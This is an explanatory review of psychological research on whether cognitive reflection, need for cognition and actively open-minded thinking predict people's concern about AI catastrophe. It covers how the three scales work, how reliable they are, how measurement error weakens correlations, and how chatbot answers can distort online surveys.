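# Cognitive reflection, need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking as predictors of concern about AI risk

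## The question and how to read the evidence

Psychologists use "cognitive style" to mean a person's stable habits of thinking, as distinct from their knowledge or ability. Three measures of it are relevant here. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) uses a few short problems with tempting wrong answers to measure cognitive reflection, the tendency to check and override a first answer. Need for cognition (NFC) is how much people say they enjoy and seek out effortful thinking. Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is the self-reported belief that one should look for evidence against one's views and revise them accordingly. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), a study of belief in AI predictions about personal behaviour, notes that the CRT measures performance, while the NFC questionnaire measures stated preferences. Some studies give all three measures to the same people, including *Understanding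 Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025).

The question is whether scores on these measures predict concern about an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable, lasting disaster. One reason to suspect they might is that experts disagree so widely. Field (2025) recounts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, puts it at effectively zero.

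Ignorance of the other side's case does not seem to explain gaps like this one. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had 22 people from two opposed camps read, forecast and argue about AI risk for eight weeks. Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither changed its views much. The researchers noticed that the concerned participants gave more weight to "theoretical arguments with multiple steps of logic", while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help people forecast. They left open whether training, personality or something else explained this difference, and cognitive style is one possible explanation.

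### The argument that people follow or reject

The best-known long version of the argument comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, and that can plan and understand what power would do for them.
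2. There are strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Building ones that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave the first three premises probabilities of 65%, 80% and 40%, which multiply to about 21%. Doubts about the remaining three premises lowered the overall estimate to roughly 5%. A year later, Carlsmith had raised it to more than 10%.

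Argument-following here means letting the steps of this argument change one's belief in its conclusion, even though the conclusion looks strange. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, an essay from February 2026, openly appeals to readers to do this, arguing that none of its premises is exotic and that the conclusion "feels wild" mostly because the situation is wild. A reader who follows the argument does not treat the conclusion's wildness as enough to refute it.

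But people can follow an argument without accepting it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lays out the case step by step and then lists the gaps in it. Most of the disagreement is over amounts. AI Impacts writes in *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* that whether the argument goes through "is a quantitative question, not an analytical one". *The basic case for doom*, for example, has four premises. A reader who gives each premise 50% arrives at about 6% for the conclusion. A reader who gives each one 80% arrives at 41%, and a reader who gives each one 20% arrives at 0.16%. The last two readers have both followed the argument, but their fourfold difference on each premise becomes a 256-fold difference on the conclusion. The probability someone gives the conclusion is therefore weak evidence of whether they followed the steps.

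### Three rival predictions

One possibility is that reflective people follow the argument and worry more as a result. Many people's first reaction to the claim that software may end humanity is that it sounds like a film plot. Someone who habitually checks first reactions would set that one aside and examine the premises, someone who enjoys effortful thinking would finish a long report, and someone who looks for evidence against their own views would take the possibility seriously. If this is right, all three measures should correlate positively with concern, and more strongly among people who have encountered the argument than among those who have only seen headlines. In experiments, a good version of the argument should change high scorers' views more than low scorers', and a bad version should change them less.

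The opposite prediction is that reflective people distrust alarming claims and worry less. On this view, alarm is the intuitive response, because a vivid story about the end of the world grips people before they have examined it. Someone who stops to check may take the outside view, which means judging a case by how often similar things have happened, and every past prophecy of humanity's end has failed. Carlsmith admitted to a background sense that visions of the future "of this type" are generally wrong, and also worried about taking most of the discussion from friends and colleagues who were "heavily selected" for concern. A passage in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes machine-learning researchers as working with a "conservative epistemology", in which people filter out a hypothesis that seems to lack evidential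 support before estimating its probability. If this account is right, the measures of reflection should correlate negatively with concern, and these correlations should resemble those between the same measures and belief in other alarming claims with little evidence behind them. Reading the argument for AI risk should barely change how concerned high scorers are.

Both predictions use the same definition of cognitive reflection, but they differ on whether alarm or dismissal is the tempting reaction to AI risk. Psychologists can tell who overrode the tempting wrong answer to a CRT problem because the right answer is known, but nobody knows the right answer about AI catastrophe.

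The scales may also have little bearing on concern about AI risk, because equally careful people start from different assumptions or have heard different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, which suggests exposure to those ideas as a rival explanation. Social circles are another. For both camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, whether their peers would change their minds was one of the most informative signs of their own future views. If explanations like these account for most of the variation in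 concern, correlations with cognitive style should be close to zero, change sign from sample to sample, and shrink further once researchers control for exposure, education and group membership.

None of this rules out an effect of cognitive style. Koçak and colleagues analysed what speakers said and made no claim about why, so a habit of thinking could still lead people to a causal premise. Need for cognition could also lead people to read more about AI, in which case cognitive style would have its effect through exposure.

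A correlation near zero is also the hardest result to interpret. It would appear if cognitive style had no influence on concern, or if reflection made half of reflective people more concerned and the other half less. To tell these apart, a researcher has to look at how widely concern varies among people who score high on reflection, or at experiments in which everyone reads the same text.

### Worry, probability and priority

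Studies of "concern" about AI risk measure at least three different things.

Worry is a feeling, and YouGov (2025) measured it by asking Americans how concerned they were about AI causing "the end of the human race on earth". The possible answers included "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked a Harvard audience to estimate the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or some equally permanent loss of human power. They told people to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely without outside interference, which probably raises the estimates.

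Priority is a judgement about what society should do. In the same questionnaire, people rated how much they agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence comes from a 2023 public statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation.

Someone may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and be very worried, while someone else puts it at 20% and worries little. One of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. People can also reject the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk without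 thinking extinction impossible. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, many of those who disagreed said that other threats were more imminent.

A cognitive style could relate differently to probability, worry and priority. A tendency to follow arguments should relate most directly to probability estimates, because the argument is about how likely something is. Worry depends a good deal on temperament and recent news, and a person who habitually checks first reactions might become less worried without changing their estimate. Priority also depends on values and on comparisons with other problems. Someone who multiplies a 1% chance by eight billion lives may rank AI near the top, while someone who estimates 20% may rank it lower because they think nothing can be done. So a study could find, without contradiction, that need for cognition predicts priority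 but is unrelated to worry.

Survey questions blur these distinctions. In their review of surveys, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out that questions about concern often leave it unclear whether people are considering how likely the danger is or only how bad it would be. Of the questions they counted in 189 public opinion studies, 88% asked what people think or believe about AI and 4% asked about emotions. Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In an earlier YouGov poll, fewer people were concerned about the end of the human race in general than about its end through certain specific causes, including AI, although the general danger includes all the specific ones. Reflective people might be more likely to catch this kind of mistake, so CRT scores could correlate with answers to a worry question for reasons that have little to do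 with AI.

Probabilities are also hard to interpret. Answers depend heavily on the time span, and 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some sceptics about catastrophe this century see a real chance of it over the next 1,000 years. A single number can also hide how little lies behind it, since someone may answer 5% after working through six premises or because they don't know. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that probability is not always the best way to express it.

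### The groups studied

The general public is the most useful group for detecting a correlation because its members differ widely in how they think and what they believe about AI. But most of them have never read the argument in any detail.

Effective altruists belong to a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and that gives much attention to AI risk. Rationalists belong to the community around LessWrong, an online forum whose members study human reasoning and have discussed AI risk since long before it was a mainstream topic. The two groups overlap, and newcomers to either hear the case for worrying about AI early on, from people they respect. If members of these communities score high on the three measures and also worry about AI, that fits the idea that reflection leads to concern equally as well as the idea that the communities attract people who like thinking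 and then teach them about AI.

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on short-range questions such as elections or prices. Their views matter because they have shown good judgement on questions with checkable answers, and because forecasting trains them to take the outside view. Nobody knows how far skill at questions that resolve within about a year carries over to questions about 2100. Researchers usually compare superforecasters with domain experts, who study AI or its risks for a living.

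### How to read a correlation

Most of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two measures follow a straight-line relation. At 1 all the data points fall on a rising line, at -1 they fall on a descending one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the share of variance the two measures have in common, which is roughly how much of the spread in one goes along with the spread in the other. An r of 0.10 means 1% shared variance, and an r of 0.30 means 9%.

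Another way to judge the size of a relationship is to count how many of 100 people who score above the median on a cognitive-style measure are also above the median in concern. If the two were unrelated, the count would be 50. The last column below gives this count, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve.

| r | Variance shared | Of 100 high scorers, number above the median in concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
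| 0.10 | 1% | 53 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 56 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67 |

So even an r of 0.30, which many psychologists would be pleased with, says little about any one person.

How much we can conclude from a small r depends on the sample size. If a study of 100 people finds an r of 0.10, the true value could plausibly lie between about -0.10 and 0.29, which is compatible with all three predictions. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to about 0.04 to 0.16.

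Two features of this subject also distort correlations. The first is range restriction, which shrinks a correlation when people in a sample score alike on one of the measures. If scores in some community spread only half as widely as in the public, a correlation of 0.30 in the public would typically be about 0.16 in the community. The second is that probability estimates are lopsided. In an earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, and the median was about 15%. With answers like these, a few very high numbers can dominate an ordinary correlation, while the tenfold difference between 0.1% and 1% barely affects it. Researchers can avoid this by correlating ranks or logarithms, which may change the results.

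A correlation of any size does not show cause. If people with a high need for cognition gave higher probabilities of harm from AI, that thinking style might have produced the belief, or a university education might have produced both. Beliefs about AI could also affect scores on thinking-style measures. Someone who joins a community because of its views on AI may learn there to agree that people should look for evidence against their own opinions, and then score higher on actively open-minded thinking.

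## What the three scales ask and measure

The CRT measures performance, while the questionnaires on need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking measure how far people agree with statements about thinking. This difference affects what a correlation with concern about AI could mean, as do the length of each scale, the wording of its items and how many people have seen them before.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

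Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of three short problems. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the person has to give the price of the ball.

Most people think of 10 cents almost at once. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05, or 5 cents. Frederick found that nearly everyone who doesn't answer 10 cents gets the problem right, so the main difficulty is noticing that the easy answer needs checking.

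The other two problems work in the same way. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, 100 machines also need five minutes to make 100 widgets, although 100 minutes is the tempting answer. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covered half the lake on day 47, although many people answer 24. The score is the number of right answers, from zero to three.

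Frederick had several reasons to think that these wrong answers tempt people. Some people who answered 5 cents had first written 10 cents and crossed it out, and nobody did the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also did much better on a similar problem about a banana and a bagel costing 37 cents together, where no wrong answer comes to mind so easily.

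Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them US students, over 26 months from January 2003. The average score was 1.24, and group averages ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at MIT. A third got nothing right and 17% got everything right.

The general public finds the test harder. In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) gave a reworded version to 539 Americans from a panel that matches the country on age, gender, ethnicity and region, and 70% scored zero. Someone who nearly caught the mistake gets the same score as someone who never paused, so a public survey that uses only these three problems mostly compares the minority who solved at least one with everyone else.

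CRT scores predict many kinds of choice. In Frederick's studies, 60% of people who got all three problems right preferred $3,800 next month to $3,400 this month, compared with 35% of those who got none right. The questions closest to AI risk were about unlikely losses. Given a choice between a certain loss of $100 and a 3% chance of losing $7,000, 63% of the lowest scorers and 28% of the highest scorers took the gamble. A person who would pay to remove a small chance of a large loss might also want society to pay to reduce a small chance of catastrophe.

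That result may not be robust, though. In *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016) asked 143 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles 11 of Frederick's questions about risk. Answers to only one of the 11 correlated reliably with CRT scores, and it was not the question about losing $7,000. Their sample was far smaller than Frederick's, so they could have missed a modest effect. They confirmed that people with high scores are less prone to belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

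### Reflection, arithmetic and intelligence

A person who rejects 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem still has to work out the right price. Among the UCLA students, CRT scores correlated at 0.58 with numeracy, which Thomson and Oppenheimer measured with 11 questions about probabilities and percentages.

Researchers can partly separate reflection from arithmetic by looking at the wrong answers. Someone who answers 10 cents accepted the tempting answer, while someone who answers 20 cents rejected it and then miscalculated. Thomson and Oppenheimer describe earlier research that scored the test this way and found that calculation ability explained why the CRT predicts good decisions, and that avoiding the tempting answer added nothing.

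The overlap with general intelligence is also large. In Frederick's data, CRT scores correlated at 0.44 with scores on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and at 0.43 with scores on the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test that employers use. Both are rough measures of ability. Welsh (2022), in *What is the CRT?*, gave 301 people several hours of tests and found a correlation of 0.63 with fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (2022), concluded that intelligence and numerical ability together account for 69% of the variance in cognitive reflection. It found no evidence of a separate reflection factor, even in tests that use words instead of numbers.

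On this evidence, a correlation between CRT scores and concern about AI would not show that reflection matters. Clever or numerate people might be more or less worried for reasons unrelated to reflection, such as working in technology. A study has to measure ability separately to rule this out, and controlling for a short vocabulary test or level of education will remove only part of ability's influence.

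Gender can cause a similar problem. In the UCLA sample, men got 66% of the CRT problems right and women got 36%. If men and women also differ in how much they worry about AI, CRT scores will correlate with worry even if reflection has no effect on it. Welsh found only a small and statistically insignificant gender gap on a longer test, so the problem may be worse in some samples than in others.

### Familiar problems and the CRT-2

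The bat-and-ball problem appears in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in newspapers and in many introductory psychology courses. Thomson and Oppenheimer asked 200 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where researchers recruit participants online, whether they had seen the three problems before. The 72% who recognised at least one averaged 1.90 right answers, against 1.29 for the rest. In another sample, of workers certified for accurate work, 94% recognised at least one problem. Hardly anyone claimed to recognise decoy questions that the researchers had just written, so people were probably not exaggerating.

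Familiarity with the problems raised CRT scores but did not clearly make them useless. The scores correlated at 0.27 with a set of other reasoning measures among people who had seen none of the problems, and at 0.17 among people who had seen all three. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Thomson and Oppenheimer saw no reason to seriously question earlier results.

People who have read popular books about cognitive biases may also be more likely to have come across the case for worrying about AI, particularly if they read forums such as LessWrong. CRT scores could therefore correlate with concern about AI risk because both reflect the same reading. A study can check for this by asking people whether they have seen the problems before.

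Thomson and Oppenheimer wrote the CRT-2 to reduce the effects of both familiarity and arithmetic. They adapted its four riddles from trick questions on the internet. One asks how much dirt is in a hole of given dimensions. The answer is none, but people are tempted to multiply the dimensions, and only 16% of the UCLA students answered correctly. Another says that Emily's father has three daughters, the first two named April and May, and asks for the third daughter's name. The answer is Emily, though the months tempt people to say June.

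The new riddles partly achieved their purpose. Their correlation with numeracy was 0.31, about half that of the original test. Men scored 61% and women 53%, a smaller gap than on the original test and not statistically significant. Between 17% and 29% of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen at least one of the riddles. These figures are about a decade old, and the riddles have since become better known because other researchers have used them.

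The CRT-2's main weakness is low reliability, the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error. Psychologists usually estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and rises when people's answers to different items agree. Among the UCLA students, alpha was only 0.51 for the CRT-2, against 0.62 for the original CRT. Combining the two into one seven-item test raised alpha to 0.71, which many researchers would accept. The combined test also spreads people's scores out more, so it suits a survey better than either short test.

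### Need for cognition

The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced need for cognition in 1982. The usual questionnaire has 18 statements, such as "the notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me". Agreeing with some of the others, such as one that describes thinking as no fun, lowers the score. The UCLA students rated each statement from 1 to 5 according to how well it described them, so totals could range from 18 to 90. They averaged 60, and the scale's reliability was 0.85.

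Eighteen statements take up a lot of room in a survey about something else, so researchers often use fewer, which lowers reliability. A standard formula for the effect of shortening a scale predicts a reliability of about 0.65 for six average statements from this questionnaire. Careful selection can avoid most of the loss. One scale of six need-for-cognition statements reached between 0.85 and 0.88, partly because all six are worded in the same direction. But very similar statements cover less of the trait, and when all six are worded in the same direction, people who tend to agree with whatever they read can distort the results.

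Frederick summarises earlier research which found that people with a high need for cognition did better at arithmetic, anagrams, trivia and college courses, and remembered more of what they read. They were also more influenced by the quality of an argument. This finding bears most directly on AI risk, because it suggests that they would be persuaded by a good case for concern but not by a bad one.

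Need for cognition correlated only weakly with measures of intelligence, although Frederick remarked that this list sounds like a description of intelligent people. Its correlation with the Wonderlic test was 0.19, and its correlations with SAT scores and numeracy among the UCLA students were close to zero. Intelligence would therefore be a less likely explanation for a correlation between need for cognition and concern about AI than for one between CRT scores and concern about AI.

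The scale doesn't measure what people use their thinking for. Someone who enjoys long arguments mainly as a chance to defend what they already believe would agree with most of the 18 statements as readily as someone who enjoys discovering mistakes.

### Actively open-minded thinking

The psychologist Jonathan Baron described actively open-minded thinking in 1985, and Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first questionnaire on it in 1997. The questionnaire still has no single standard version. According to *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023), it grew to 41 items by 2007 as its developers added statements on dogmatism, absolute thinking and openness to other values. The developers later dropped many of these statements because the items measured something else or favoured people with liberal or secular views. A 30-item version followed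 in 2016, along with a 16-item short form.

Stanovich and Toplak now recommend 13 items, with an estimated reliability of 0.84. People respond on a six-point scale with no neutral option. Typical statements are that considering too many opinions leads to muddled thinking and that "changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Agreeing with either lowers the score, while agreeing that a person should always consider new information raises it.

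Other researchers use shorter versions with seven to ten items. Baron and Streicher (2021), in *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, report that the main versions give similar results. They describe actively open-minded thinking as a set of standards for how to think. According to a description of Baron's own scale, *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, the scale assesses whether people believe that such thinking is good. A high score therefore means that someone endorses the standards, whether or not they meet them.

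Pennycook and colleagues made an eight-item version about evidence, the AOT-E. One item is "one should disregard evidence that conflicts with your established beliefs", and agreeing with it lowers a person's score. The scale's reliability was 0.87 among 375 Mechanical Turk workers but only 0.72 in the more representative sample. People who score higher on the AOT-E tend to be more doubtful of conspiracy theories and paranormal claims, so it is an obvious choice for testing whether reflective people would also doubt warnings about AI.

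However, Stanovich and Toplak argue that religious people tend to read the word "beliefs" in the scale's items as meaning their faith, while secular people think of something trivial that they could easily give up. Secular people would then score higher even if they were just as stubborn about their own deepest convictions. Pennycook and colleagues tested this by replacing "beliefs" with "opinions" for half of their representative sample, along with a few smaller changes. The average score rose from 57 to 66 out of 100, and the share of people at or below the midpoint fell from 43% to 20%.

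The change also weakened the scale's correlations with other attitudes. Stanovich and Toplak report that its correlation with religious belief went from -0.42 to -0.20. If religious and secular people see AI differently, researchers using the "beliefs" version could mistake that difference for an effect of open-mindedness. Comparing results across studies therefore requires knowing which wording each one used.

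### What self-descriptions miss

People who want to seem thoughtful can raise their scores on the questionnaires, but not on the CRT unless they look up the answers. Few people like to think of themselves as lazy or closed-minded, and it is usually obvious which response sounds better. Among the 375 Mechanical Turk workers who took the AOT-E, 81% placed themselves above the midpoint. Some of them were surely right, but we cannot tell which ones from the questionnaire.

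People who answer honestly may still be describing how they think about easy topics. This would help to explain a result that Stanovich and Toplak call "disconcerting". Their scales predict performance on a wide range of reasoning tasks, in many cases even after researchers control for intelligence, but they do not predict who avoids myside bias, the tendency to seek and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already wants to be true. The result is puzzling because resisting this bias is close to the definition of actively open-minded thinking.

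In an experiment on how people generate arguments and evaluate evidence, neither actively open-minded thinking nor need for cognition correlated significantly with myside bias. In another study, liberals and conservatives who scored high on actively open-minded thinking disagreed more about climate change than those who scored low, although a later study did not find this pattern.

Stanovich and Toplak suggest that myside bias depends more on the belief than on the person. People resist evidence against beliefs they hold with strong emotional commitment, whatever they think about evidence in general. Baron similarly proposes that people may endorse good standards but not always apply them to the issues they care most about.

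If they are right, the scale's usefulness for AI risk depends on whom researchers study. Most people have little invested in any view about AI catastrophe, so their general attitude to evidence could influence what they conclude. For someone whose career or friendships depend on taking AI risk seriously, or on dismissing it, a high score would be poor evidence that they had weighed both sides.

### How much the measures overlap

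If the three scales measure one habit of reflection, they should correlate strongly. The table gives their correlations with one another and with measures of ability. Welsh combined the CRT with the CRT-2, while the other CRT results use only the original three problems.

| Measures | r | People | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRT and need for cognition | 0.22 | 944 | Frederick |
| CRT and need for cognition | 0.20 | about 130 | Thomson and Oppenheimer |
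| CRT with CRT-2, and actively open-minded thinking | 0.27 | 300 | Welsh |
| CRT and SAT | 0.44 | 434 | Frederick |
| CRT and Wonderlic | 0.43 | 921 | Frederick |
| CRT with CRT-2, and fluid ability | 0.63 | about 300 | Welsh |
| Need for cognition and Wonderlic | 0.19 | 276 | Frederick |
| Need for cognition and SAT | 0.30 | 64 | Frederick |

The CRT is closer to intelligence tests than to either questionnaire. The CRT and need for cognition have a correlation of 0.22, which means they share about 5% of their variance. Of 100 people who score above the median on the CRT, only about 57 would also score above the median in need for cognition. The correlation may be even weaker in some groups, since Thomson and Oppenheimer found no significant correlation among their Mechanical Turk workers.

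The need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking questionnaires are only moderately related. In a sample of 399 Americans, a scale of actively open-minded thinking correlated at 0.33 with a scale of preference for effortful thinking, a measure close to need for cognition. Stanovich and Toplak report that their 30-item scale of actively open-minded thinking predicted scores on 17 of 20 tests of rational thinking even after controlling for cognitive ability, so it measures something that intelligence tests largely do not measure.

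Because the three measures overlap so little, one could predict concern about AI while the others do not, and studies that use different scales may get different results without contradicting each other. A study that gives only the CRT cannot show whether need for cognition or actively open-minded thinking predicts concern.

### From fifteen scales to four styles

Psychologists have published many other questionnaires on thinking styles, under names such as faith in intuition, need for closure and intellectual humility. The Comprehensive Thinking Styles Questionnaire came out of an attempt to find out how many different styles these questionnaires measure. Its developers collected 265 statements from 15 scales and gave 774 people a random selection of them along with the CRT. They kept 50 statements that correlated at least moderately with CRT scores, then cut these to 24 over five more studies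 with 1,196 people.

The 24 statements fall into four groups of six. Each group measures a style that is related to the others but distinct from them:

- **Actively open-minded thinking:** letting evidence count for more than loyalty to one's beliefs.
- **Close-minded thinking:** seeing truth as black and white.
- **Preference for intuitive thinking:** trusting hunches and gut feelings.
- **Preference for effortful thinking:** enjoying hard thinking and feeling good at it.

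The strongest correlation between any two of these was -0.46, between actively open-minded thinking and preference for intuition. Someone who likes hard thinking may therefore trust their gut at other times, or be unwilling to give up a belief.

The questionnaire's developers also compared it with a six-item CRT in surveys of about 2,100 people in the United States and Canada in August 2020. Actively open-minded thinking predicted people's views about COVID-19 significantly better than the CRT did in six of eight comparisons, which covered false beliefs about the disease, attitudes to vaccines, willingness to be vaccinated, and the ability to tell true news from false. Among Americans, its correlation with false beliefs about the disease was -0.58, compared with -0.30 for the CRT.

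The open-mindedness scale's higher reliability explains only a little of its advantage over the CRT. In the American sample, its reliability was 0.89 and the CRT's was 0.70. Correcting for unreliability gives correlations of about -0.61 for open-mindedness and -0.36 for the CRT, still a wide gap.

The form of the questions could also explain some of open-mindedness's advantage over the CRT as a predictor. In this questionnaire, agreeing with a statement always lowers the open-mindedness score, so people who tend to agree with everything will score low, and they will also agree with false statements about COVID-19. That would produce a correlation even if open-mindedness had no effect. The CRT avoids this problem because it has no statements to agree with. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because open-mindedness also better predicted how well people told true headlines from false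 ones, and calling every headline accurate doesn't improve performance on that task.

The same habit could distort a survey on AI risk. If people are asked how much they agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, those who habitually agree with statements would appear both closed-minded and concerned. This would push the correlation between open-mindedness and concern downwards. Mixing statements worded in opposite directions would reduce the problem.

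The questionnaire's makers selected statements that correlated with CRT scores, so it is unlikely to capture any kind of reflection that the CRT misses. Five of its six statements about actively open-minded thinking also mention beliefs, so it may have the same wording problem that Stanovich and Toplak found in older scales. In the sample of 399 Americans, its correlation with religious belief was -0.49.

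### How unreliable measures weaken a correlation

Random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If someone guesses one CRT answer correctly, or ticks "agree" when they meant to tick "disagree", their score moves for reasons that have nothing to do with how they think. These errors do not follow concern about AI, so they blur the relation between the two. Psychologists call this attenuation, and when the errors are independent its expected size follows a simple formula:

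observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between cognitive reflection and concern about AI is 0.20 and both measures have a reliability of 0.6, researchers would on average observe a correlation of 0.12 (0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.6)). A study needs about 195 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 by the usual standard, and about 540 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.12.

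Thomson and Oppenheimer's results show how much measurement error can lower a correlation. They found a correlation of 0.51 between the CRT and the CRT-2, which had reliabilities of only 0.62 and 0.51. Correcting for this error, by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, gives 0.91. The two tests therefore seem to measure nearly the same trait, with a lot of error in each. The same correction raises the correlation between the original CRT and numeracy from 0.58 to 0.86, so by this estimate the CRT is almost as strongly related to numeracy as to the CRT-2.

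The next table applies the formula to a true correlation of 0.20 between each thinking style and concern about AI. The reliabilities of the thinking-style measures come from the studies above. Concern is measured with a single survey question, and its reliability of 0.6 is a guess.

| Thinking-style measure | Reliability | Expected r when the true r is 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRT-2 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
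| CRT | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| CRT with CRT-2 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| AOT-E, "opinions" version | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Actively open-minded thinking, 13 items | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Need for cognition, 18 items | 0.85 | 0.14 |

A longer measure of thinking style helps less than one might expect, because the single question about concern is still unreliable. If researchers replaced that question with a scale with a reliability of 0.9, even the three-item CRT would show a correlation of 0.15. Surveys with only one question about AI catastrophe are therefore likely to understate any link with thinking style, even if they measure thinking style well.

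Researchers can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the same square root. This enlarges the margin of error in the same proportion, so it does not make a small study more precise. For example, an observed correlation of 0.12 in a sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. After correction, the correlation is 0.20 and the margin is about 0.10. The correction also does not remove confounding. If CRT scores correlate with concern only because both depend on numeracy, correcting for attenuation will make the misleading correlation larger.

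### Chatbot answers in online surveys

Someone taking an online survey can paste its questions into a chatbot, and a program can complete the whole survey without anyone reading it. Any current chatbot can solve the bat-and-ball problem, whose answer is widely available online. It can also fill in a questionnaire about thinking, and will probably endorse considering evidence and enjoying hard problems, since those answers sound best.

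Chatbot responses can create a false correlation as well as add random error. In a hypothetical sample, CRT scores and worry about AI are unrelated among the human participants, whose CRT scores are spread as in Frederick's data. Chatbots write one in ten of the responses and get all three problems right. If the worry they report averages one standard deviation above the human average, which is higher than about 84% of people if worry follows a bell curve, the combined sample will show a correlation of about 0.13. If it averages one standard deviation below, the correlation will be about -0.13.

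So a modest share of chatbot responses could produce a false correlation as large as a true correlation of 0.20 would appear after attenuation. Its direction would depend on how the chatbots answer questions about AI, which may vary between models. A large sample would not remove the false correlation and would only make it look more certain.

The correlations between the scales in this section come from data gathered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so such chatbots did not affect them. Most surveys about AI catastrophe are more recent, so chatbots could have affected their results. Writing new riddles, as Thomson and Oppenheimer did, helps when participants remember the old ones, but a chatbot can solve many new riddles too. Testing people in person without their phones is more dependable, but it costs more and makes it harder to recruit a representative sample of the public.

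## Whether reflective people doubt alarming claims in general

The idea that reflective people would worry less about AI assumes that they distrust dramatic claims in general. In psychological studies, people who score high on measures of reflection do tend to reject conspiracy theories and the paranormal. But those who score high on actively open-minded thinking are also more likely than others to call global warming a serious problem, so they don't doubt every alarming claim.

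### Conspiracy theories, the paranormal and science

Pennycook and colleagues surveyed 1,692 Americans in three samples to see which beliefs go with high scores on the AOT-E, their scale measuring how far people think they should change their minds in response to evidence. The 375 Mechanical Turk workers in the first sample rated 15 general conspiracy claims, such as that a small secret group makes all major world decisions, and 22 paranormal claims, on topics such as mind reading, unlucky black cats and the Loch Ness monster. Higher AOT-E scores went with less belief in the conspiracies (r = -0.36) and the paranormal (r = -0.40), and with more acceptance of nine scientific claims (r = 0.65).

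A correlation of 0.65 is suspiciously large for two sets of attitudes, and Pennycook and colleagues thought it was probably inflated. The workers leaned liberal, and their version of the scale used the ambiguous word "beliefs". In the second sample, which was closer to the US population, 268 people took a version that used "opinions" instead. The correlations were mostly smaller but in the same direction. The table compares these correlations with those for the CRT, which all 539 people took.

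| Claim | r with AOT-E ("opinions") | r with CRT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General conspiracy theories | -0.25 | -0.13 |
| Paranormal claims | -0.22 | -0.19 |
| Religious claims, such as heaven and angels | -0.20 | -0.17 |
| Vaccines can cause autism | -0.38 | -0.19 |
| Genetically modified foods are a health hazard | -0.14 | -0.22 |
| Technology causes more problems than it helps solve | -0.31 | -0.12 |
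| Nuclear power is safe and viable | -0.11 | 0.15 |
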